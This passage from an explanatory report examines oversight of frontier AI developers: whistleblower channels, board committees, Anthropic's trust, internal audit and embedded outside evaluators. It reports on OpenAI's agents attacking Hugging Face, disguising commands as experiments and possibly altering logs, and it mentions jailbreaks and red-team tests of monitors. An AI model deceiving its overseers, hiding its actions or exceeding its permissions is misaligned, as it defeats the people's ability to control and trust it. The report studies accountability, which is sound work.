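SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and its response. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any accused in them. This is the clearest example in American AI law of requiring a company to answer warnings and give them a second route. New York's RAISE Act has no comparable requirement, although the state's general labour law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

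The EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations of the act. A company's internal channel must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive also protects people who go public if they reported a violation and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if the public faces imminent danger. This gives companies a reason to respond, because one that ignores a report may lose its legal power to punish the person who takes it to a newspaper. Like Anthropic's channel, though, the directive covers violations, so it may not help someone who thinks a lawful decision is dangerous.

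### False alarms, overloaded recipients and leaks

Stopping work for doubtful alerts is expensive, but it can be worthwhile even when each alert is probably false. Suppose, with invented figures, that halting a test for a day costs $50,000 and a real incident would cost $10 million. If a halt would prevent the incident, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.5%, so the company should accept up to 199 false alarms for each real one. On these figures, even if OpenAI's on-call staff were right on June 27 that the alert was probably harmless, letting the test run could still have been a mistake. Halting a public launch costs far more, so the threshold there would be different.

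The harder problem is that people have limited attention for alerts. If each serious alert takes 30 minutes to check, 16 fill one person's eight-hour shift. After a few weeks of false alarms, the person on call will start to clear alerts faster and less carefully. Companies can grade alerts by severity so that only a few reach senior people, but a grade given too early tends to go unrevised, as the "low" rating at Services Australia suggests. Someone should therefore recheck low-rated cases periodically, and the routine risk report is a natural place to do it.

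The usual argument for telling fewer people is the risk of leaks, which is serious when a government website has an unrepaired weakness. Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. By then the portal had been offline for three days, so secrecy protected less than before. Officials were also thinking about publicity, since a briefing for the minister that same day flagged the media interest in AI security.

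Keeping warnings within a small group doesn't reliably prevent leaks either. A month before OpenAI published its own account, people familiar with the investigation told Satter and colleagues about earlier signs of strange behaviour by the company's models. SB 53 would not have protected an employee for talking to a reporter, so any employee who did took a considerable risk.

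## What can boards and outside trustees oversee?

Unlike anyone in management, a board of directors can overrule a chief executive who wants to launch an unsafe model, or replace one who won't listen. But directors depend on management for most of what they know, so these powers only help if someone tells them about a problem in time.

### Strong powers, little information

Directors can appoint and dismiss the chief executive, demand information from anyone in the company, and reverse management's decisions. In the invented case of the model that scored 57%, the risk officer lost the argument with the chief executive, and only the board committee could still change the outcome.

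Boards meet rarely, though. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, 2026, two weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. If a board meets every 13 weeks, a given two-week period has a 2/13 chance, or about 15%, of including a scheduled meeting. With monthly meetings, the chance is about 46%. A board therefore needs a rule about which events require an extra meeting.

Directors also tend to see what managers choose to show them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* describes a "clueless board" that leaves AI to the chief technology officer and receives a sanitised two-page update every quarter. It cites survey figures showing that two-thirds of directors say their boards don't know enough about AI, and only 27% have formally added AI governance to their committees' charters. Most of these directors oversee companies that use AI rather than build it,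 and directors of a frontier developer should know more. But someone can be very good at running a large company and still be unable to judge whether a test brought out a model's full abilities.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's board used its strongest power on November 17, 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI, and the directors had no legal duty to maximise investors' returns. Even so, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

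The directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't keep the company running without its staff. Many employees held shares that would have lost much of their value if OpenAI had collapsed, and the directors gave them few details that might have persuaded them. A board that plans to dismiss its chief executive needs a successor the staff will accept and reasons it can make public.

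The crisis is weaker evidence about release decisions, since the stated issue was Altman's candour rather than a particular model. Employees have much less reason to quit over a two-week launch delay than over the loss of their chief executive. A board may therefore find the power to delay a release more useful than the power to dismiss the chief executive, even though dismissal looks like the stronger formal power.

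### What a risk committee needs

A board risk committee is a small group of directors who give risk the time that the full board can't. To do more than read slides, it needs:

- Independent members, who don't work for the company and wouldn't lose much money if a launch were late.
- A written mandate that lists the decisions it must review, what it may block and how soon management must tell it about an incident. Otherwise, management decides what the committee's business is.
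- Its own advisers, with enough time and technical skill to read the original test results.
- Direct access to the executive risk officer and the auditors, including meetings without the chief executive.

The CLS Blue Sky post recommends spreading AI oversight across existing committees rather than creating a new one. This suits a bank or a retailer, where AI raises separate questions about staff, spending and security. At a frontier developer, the most serious risks come from the product itself. If three committees each oversee part of a launch, each may assume that another has checked the dangerous part.

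### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee took its present form in September 2024, when Altman left it and Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Fortune (2024) reported that its powers grew from making recommendations to supervising safety evaluations and delaying launches. OpenAI described this a little more cautiously, saying that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board". The other members were Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive and the only director who voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

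#### What changed in the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, reviews each one.

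The committee is now part of the Foundation's board, and it can require the company to add mitigations or halt a release. Its chair sits on the Foundation's board and may not join the company's board, but he can observe the company's board meetings. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh the stockholders' financial interests.

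This is the strongest board oversight that any frontier developer has described, and there is some evidence that the committee uses it. In late 2025, Kolter declined to tell a reporter whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality (Fortune, 2025). Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman in May 2026, he said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said that there had been no pushback.

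Directors at OpenAI have changed release dates, so their committee does not exist only for show. But the public doesn't know which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted or whether they made the models safer. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything expensive.

#### What it might not have known

The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, so the committee's power over releases could not have prevented it. The committee also oversees model development, and could have raised questions earlier if it had known about the warning signs. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about them. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation.

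Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the people who know most about OpenAI's models work for the managers the committee is supposed to check. Under the agreements, the company must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but the company hasn't published what it provides.

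OpenAI also hasn't released the contract that gives the committee its approval right or the board resolution that sets out its authority, and it hasn't explained which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions. For example, managers might consider restarting a paused training run to be an ordinary research decision and believe they don't need the committee's approval.

#### Are the members independent?

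Until recently, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. A director who sits on both boards has to represent the company and also act as a check on it.

The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to find a second director who would serve only the Foundation. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its board and to the committee. He will be a non-voting observer on the company's board, so the appointment appears to meet the requirement. It also gives Kolter a colleague who can question test results in detail. Christiano isn't a complete outsider, since he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation,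 where he will withdraw from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. His withdrawal avoids a conflict of interest but deprives the government of an experienced evaluator.

The next test may be a stock listing, which OpenAI could pursue as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The company can't remove the Foundation's right to appoint its directors unless the Foundation consents in writing and gives the attorneys general 21 days' notice. But the committee's approval right depends on the unpublished contract, and OpenAI has not publicly confirmed that this right would survive a listing.

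### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to weigh the public's interests, but its founders didn't think that was enough. Anthropic points out that directors of such a company are still accountable only to stockholders, so it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by the outside lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, explains that the trust would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors.

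The trust's appointees now hold a majority of the seats on Anthropic's board. Anthropic announced that they gained it when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, which then had seven members. According to Anthropic, existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and they also advise the board and management.

#### Who votes on what after the listing

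Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, with five classes of shares. The table is based on descriptions in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of general votes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders control | 50.1% of general votes, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose |
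| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or stop a launch. It has to persuade its directors to act, or replace them with others who will. On a board of seven with four trust-appointed directors, all four would have to agree to overrule Amodei if the other three supported him. Persuading or replacing directors is slow compared with a launch, so the trust influences the company mostly through the directors it appoints long before any dispute.

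According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the October 2026 filing were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither manages Anthropic, which is good for independence, but neither has Kolter's or Christiano's background in AI research, so they need technical advisers even more than OpenAI's committee does. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board. Nasdaq usually requires that only independent directors sit on the nominating committee, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls a majority of board seats, and the company has used the exemption to put Amodei on that committee as well.

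Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, is one of the seven co-founders behind the Class F share. A committee that thought he was too lenient about risk might have the unusual problem of confronting one of the company's controlling owners.

#### What the trustees know, and who could overrule them

Nobody outside Anthropic can say with confidence what the company must tell the trustees. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, complained in July that the trust operated "in near-total opacity". Its governing agreement was not public, its trustees served terms of only one year, and stockholders had poorly understood powers to override it. Without a right to see incident reports and test results, trustees would depend for information on the managers and directors they are supposed to hold to account.

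The original design let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Its drafters meant this as a failsafe against trustees who misbehaved. The listing changed who holds the votes. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the listing documents by thezvi, who blogs about AI, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

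If that reading is right, the trust protects Anthropic's mission much better against outside investors than against its founders. It could keep a hedge fund from forcing a reckless launch, but probably could not stop a launch that the founders and most of the staff wanted. Even in a dispute it would lose, the trust would have some influence, because the founders would have to overrule it openly, and a public fight with trustees who have no money at stake would be embarrassing.

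Thezvi also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. But trustees who mainly choose directors need good judgement about people more than an understanding of cybersecurity tests, as long as some of the directors they appoint understand those tests.

The founders' control ends once most of them have left. The Class F share then disappears, and the board divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Staggering the terms slows hostile takeovers because a new owner can't replace all the directors at once.

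### Google, Meta and xAI

Much less is known about board oversight at the other leading developers. Meta's framework gives its board no stated power over releases, and the role of Google's and xAI's directors is unclear. All three companies have promised a board committee under the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026.

Shareholders are unlikely to make up for weak boards. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, concentrated power in Musk's hands when it went public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. At Meta, activists raised children's safety at annual meetings for years but had little success because the company resisted them. They were right about the risk to the company, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

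### What the law asks of directors

Under Delaware's Caremark standard, named after a 1996 court case, directors must set up a system for reporting critical risks and then pay attention to it. A board could breach this duty by never asking for reports on dangerous model behaviour, or by receiving such reports and ignoring them.

The Caremark duty gives directors a personal reason to demand information, but it is narrow. Courts usually require bad faith, so directors who made an honest effort and misjudged a risk are unlikely to be held liable. Directors also owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, so a disaster that mostly hurts strangers matters in such a case only to the extent that it costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost business. The duty also doesn't specify how much risk a board should accept.

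OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission goes much further, but it is hard to enforce because outsiders rarely see directors' reasons. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule, citing the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The incidents alone don't establish a breach, because directors could have considered only the mission and still missed the danger, or nobody may have brought the question to them. The attorneys general would need the committee's records to find out which happened.

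### Would an Oversight Board for AI work?

Yoshino and Lemos think AI companies need a body more independent than a board committee. Both are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The body they propose would make specific decisions, some binding and others advisory, and the company would respond publicly to both.

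The oversight body's funding would be irrevocable, so the company couldn't punish a ruling by cutting the budget. Members would come from around the world and serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. They would judge the company against standards it couldn't change for convenience, and publish their reasons. Anthropic's trust, as Yoshino and Lemos describe it, falls short on several of these points.

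Advocates of the Oversight Board model have an obvious interest in it, but they can also point to the Board's record. The Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions on whether Meta must leave a post up or take it down. It has also made more than 300 recommendations, and by the Board's own count Meta has adopted about 75% of them in whole or in part. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes obey a body it created. It is weaker evidence that a company will obey when a lot of money is at stake, because restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing and delaying a frontier model could cost a developer billions.

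Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that content moderation differs from AI governance, but argue that the principles for constraining private power carry over. Independent funding and protection from dismissal do carry over well. The procedure is harder to transfer:

- A dispute over a post usually begins after someone has published or removed it, and the members can read it for themselves. A release decision comes before the harm, and the evidence is a set of technical results that even specialists interpret differently.
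- Meta can restore a post if it removed it by mistake. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights people have already downloaded.
- Publishing full reasons is harmless in most disputes over posts. A full explanation of why a model is dangerous might include an unrepaired security flaw or a hint for making a weapon.
- International human rights law, the external standard on which the Oversight Board relies, has a lot to say about free speech. It doesn't say what chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is acceptable.

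An outside body can make decisions quickly, but it may need much longer to understand the evidence. The Oversight Board has had an expedited procedure since 2023 that can produce a decision within 48 hours, which works because members need to understand only one post and its context. An AI body that first saw the evidence two days before a launch would have to trust the company's summary or block the launch out of caution. To avoid that choice, its members would have to follow the model's development for months with their own technical staff, and they would then be doing the job of a board risk committee.

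A small committee inside the company's governance is therefore better suited to urgent decisions, as long as it has the staff and access that OpenAI's seems to lack. An outside body would be more useful for questions that can wait, such as whether executives had good grounds for overruling their safety advisers six months earlier. It could publish its reasons with the dangerous details removed, and companies would know in advance that someone independent would read the records of their decisions. The two delays that Kolter mentioned in court would be good first cases, since the models involved may well be public by now.

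## Who checks that a framework is followed and works?

Companies mostly check themselves. A few outside groups, mainly METR, have examined parts of what Anthropic and OpenAI do, but the companies chose these groups and decided much of what the groups could see and publish.

### Three questions a checker can ask

A checker can ask whether staff followed the framework's procedure, whether the safeguards work, and whether the company judged the risk correctly. A company can pass the first two checks and still fail the third, as in the following invented case.

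A framework requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 60% of a set of 200 hazardous tasks, with one attempt at each task. Two managers must sign the result. Below the threshold, the company needs only its ordinary filter, which must block at least 95% of dangerous requests. A new model's evaluation file contains a score of 41%, both signatures, and a test in which the filter blocked 490 of 500 requests.

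One reviewer finds every item the framework requires in the file, so the company followed its procedure. A second reviewer sends the filter 500 new requests, and it blocks 485, which is about as well as the company claims it works.

A third reviewer asks whether 41% is a fair measure of what an attacker could do with the model. Attackers can try again after a failure, and for many tasks they can tell when an answer works. If the model had a 41% chance on every task, it would solve about 79% of them within three attempts (1 − 0.59³). If it always solved the same 82 tasks and never the others, more attempts wouldn't raise its score. The file doesn't show which is true, so the reviewer repeats the test with three attempts per task. The model solves 68%, which means the company should have been using the stronger safeguards all along, although nobody broke a rule.

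*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risks. A compliance review is easier because the reviewer needs the framework and the company's records but not a theory of how attackers behave. It is still worth doing because a company that skips its own tests has no evidence for anyone to assess.

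The second question can go unanswered even when the checker is highly skilled. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the Institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) slightly overstates the problem when it concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word. Outside testers did examine the launch version, although OpenAI organised those tests itself.

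### Internal audit

Internal audit, the third line of the three lines model, is a permanent team that reports to the board. People also use "internal audit" loosely for any check a company runs on itself, such as a safety team's review of its own tests.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) gives three reasons for having such a team. The team could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. The second reason seems the strongest, because directors otherwise learn about risk mainly from the managers they oversee.

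Schuett also names three limits of internal audit. It adds friction, senior management can capture it, and its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise an ineffective practice. The last limit matters a great deal for AI. In the invented case, an auditor hired from a bank would probably have checked the signatures and not thought to ask about the number of attempts.

Schuett's evidence on internal audit comes from other sectors, where studies associate it with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. Well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, so these associations don't show that the auditors caused the results. He found no earlier study of the benefits and limits of internal audit at frontier AI developers.

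#### What to audit, with whom and how often

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) identifies four practical choices, the first of which is what to audit.

| Level | What auditors examine | How fast findings go stale | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, refusals, quality of the tests | Fast | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, protection of model weights, incident response | Moderately | Medium |
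| Governance | Release decisions, escalation, overrides, board oversight | Slowly | Low |

Model-level audits examine the source of danger directly, but they need scarce specialists and become outdated as people find new ways around the safeguards. Because outside evaluators already do some of this work, an internal team could add more at the other two levels, where ordinary auditing skills are also more useful. At the system level, for example, it could check whether an overnight alert reaches someone who knows they are allowed to stop a training run.

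The rating for governance may be too optimistic. Gomez and colleagues assume that governance structures rarely change, but Anthropic revised its framework several times in early 2026.

They favour a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. Employees can see the most sensitive material with less risk of leaks, while outsiders add expertise and credibility. Management could more easily influence a team of employees alone, particularly if its members own shares that could lose value if a launch is delayed.

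The third choice is how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, or about three between annual audits. They recommend auditing different things at different intervals. A yearly audit might be enough for how the board receives reports, but it would miss most of the changes in how AI agents are monitored.

The last choice is how much access auditors get. They can read organisation charts and policies; internal reports, incident records and interview notes; or technical material such as logs and code. More access improves audits but increases the risk of leaks. To limit that risk, a company could give auditors different levels of access, have them work in a closed environment, or set their permissions to expire.

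These recommendations come from professional auditing standards and published research. Nobody has yet compared the options at an AI developer, so the ratings in the table are informed judgements rather than measurements.

### How an outside compliance review could work

An internal auditor reports to the board, so customers, rivals and the public may never learn what the audit found. Homewood and colleagues explain how an outside reviewer could check a company's compliance and reassure these groups as well.

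#### Who reviews

The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience of compliance reviews and know little about frontier AI. Evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research have the opposite profile. Homewood and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, although shared responsibility can make it harder to say who missed a problem. (METR is also one of the institutions to which the paper's authors belong.)

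Law firms could also do the review, and in many countries attorney-client privilege would protect their findings from disclosure. This could encourage a company to be frank with its reviewer, but it could also keep embarrassing findings from the people the review was meant to reassure.

#### What reviewers see and how they test it

The shallowest reviews cover only organisation charts, board minutes and public statements. Deeper reviews add internal reports and approval emails, then staff interviews and message threads, and finally test results, logs and monitoring tools. A reviewer who sees only the first group can confirm that a developer has formally set up a safety committee, but not that it considers the committee's advice.

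Most frameworks are too vague to test as written. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating each commitment into controls that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. For example, the aim of keeping a safety case accurate after release could become two named monitors and a quarterly threat review. The reviewer then tests a random selection.

Testing a random sample of controls is better at finding widespread neglect than a single serious failure. Suppose a company has 100 controls, five of which don't work, and a reviewer tests 20 at random. The chance of finding at least one of the five is about 68%. If only one control has failed, the chance of finding it is 20%, even though it might be the one that lets staff shut down a runaway agent. A reviewer should therefore test the most important controls every time and a random sample of the rest.

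This method doesn't work for a promise that the company "may" do something. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before a final decision. Homewood and colleagues would replace this with a condition that triggers the consultation.

#### What the public learns

Homewood and colleagues outline three versions of a review.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
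|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and evaluation group | Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Charts, minutes and public documents | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical data |
| Publication | The fact that a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fell short | No delay to its plans | Delay of certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay of certain actions until it complies in key areas |

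The minimalist version of the review has little value for outsiders. A company could announce that a well-known accounting firm had reviewed its framework, and the public wouldn't know whether the company had passed. Homewood and colleagues themselves warn that an inaccurate review can create a false sense of security.

Employees may also withhold information because they fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, or stand to gain from a launch. Private interviews help, but only if staff believe their managers can't work out who said what.

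### What companies have promised and what reviewers have done

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance with their frameworks. Anthropic promised a procedural review, which checks whether the company followed its own steps. Such a review would have missed the mistake in the invented case. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that outside assurance at AI developers covered compliance with safety frameworks.

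OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives a narrower purpose for outside testing, which is to confirm or add evidence to claims about models' capabilities and mitigations. Such testing would not necessarily show whether the Safety Advisory Group had met.

METR has done more to check whether Anthropic judged the risk correctly. According to METR, its staff reviewed a pilot risk report in October 2025, a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and a section of a broader report in May. They then reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report, in October and November. In these reviews, METR looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's argument that the risk is low, but doesn't build its own risk estimate from scratch.

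For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) also received an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 report. This access lets METR judge whether Anthropic has hidden anything important, which ordinary readers cannot do.

However, the public still has to trust a good deal that it cannot check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal tests and a survey of how staff use its models. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of the report.

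Tests of safeguards provide the clearest evidence that outsiders find problems. One METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR published the results in March 2026. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, followed in October. Both exercises found several new vulnerabilities, but one or two people working for three weeks can't show that they found all of them.

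### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate a failure, its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26.

| What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | The ability to run the model behind about 95% of the agents |
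| More than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | A mandate to examine safeguards, training or OpenAI's response |

OpenAI originally planned for the investigation to take two days. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they pointed out that this selection was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, it gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple rule meant to find every agent that had used the main message board.

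To check this larger set, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Comparing two records is a standard way to find gaps, and any reviewer of an AI company could do the same. But OpenAI supplied both records, so the check would have been less likely to detect deliberate concealment.

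The investigators could reconstruct what the agents did, but they could not rule out that agents had altered logs without leaving a trace. More than 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked as small experiments. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. It therefore did not establish whether OpenAI had followed its framework, which would be the purpose of a compliance review.

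Another weakness was that the investigators delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had supplied about 5% of the agents involved. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), far too much for three people to read in six days, and the realistic alternative was to read only a small part of the material. The copies made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and METR acknowledged that it might not have detected deliberate lies. A longer investigation could have used another company's model and checked more of its work by hand.

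METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI agreed to let METR describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This statement at least helps readers see the limits of the evidence.

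A month earlier, METR had proposed that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder. At OpenAI, METR could not run the main model or analyse its training data.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for an extended period instead of testing a finished model from outside. Under Anthropic's plan, evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This access could in principle let them answer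 all three of a checker's questions.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. On October 15, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR, which Reuters describes in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

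Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, so the final terms suggest that negotiation or publicity helped limit that control.

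Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on November 16.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
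|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a broader study of monitoring still under discussion |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about models used only internally |
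| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These projects are useful but fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

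In a large company, the person with useful information is often someone nobody thought to put on the list of people to interview. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

Apollo also can't publish something it learned in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against gossip and gives it some power over inconvenient testimony. But OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its own limits as an essential part of the agreement.

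In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The evaluators will study models, training and tests, so even if all four projects produce excellent reports, the public may not learn whether leadership overruled an adviser or skipped a review.

A dispute over firings at OpenAI may also make employees say less to outside assessors, whichever side is right. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this.

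### Can anyone make outside checks reliable?

#### The company pays and chooses

A small audit firm that depends on one large client has particular reason to be lenient. Homewood and colleagues recommend reviewers who don't also sell the company consulting or model testing. In an open letter, a group of evaluators similarly argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

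Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, so they should not, for instance, own its shares or receive its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, so Accenture doesn't seem to meet this requirement.

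METR avoids the payment problem by relying on donors, who pledged around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it still depends on companies for access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR admitted that the need for good relationships had affected which redactions it contested, and that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims. It made a similar admission in its Hugging Face report, although it stands by the substance of its claims and conclusions there.

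So donations remove only one of the two forms of dependence. A stronger arrangement would let a board committee appoint the reviewer for a fixed term, with access that management can't withdraw after a harsh report. The committee would also need to be independent, or the chief executive would still choose the reviewer indirectly.

#### Few people are qualified

The same outside reviewers often check more than one developer. METR, for example, has staff embedded at Anthropic and reviews Anthropic's risk reports. It has also tested OpenAI's monitoring and has agreed to assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A flaw in METR's methods could affect the checks on both developers at once.

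Companies could reserve scarce experts, such as METR or Apollo, for judging whether a test measures the danger, and have accountants and security auditors check signatures, access permissions and escalation drills. This division suits the three questions fairly well, because answering the first takes the least knowledge of AI and answering the last takes the most. The two groups would also have to talk to each other, since an accountant might find that a test was missing without realising why it mattered.

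#### Secrets may leak

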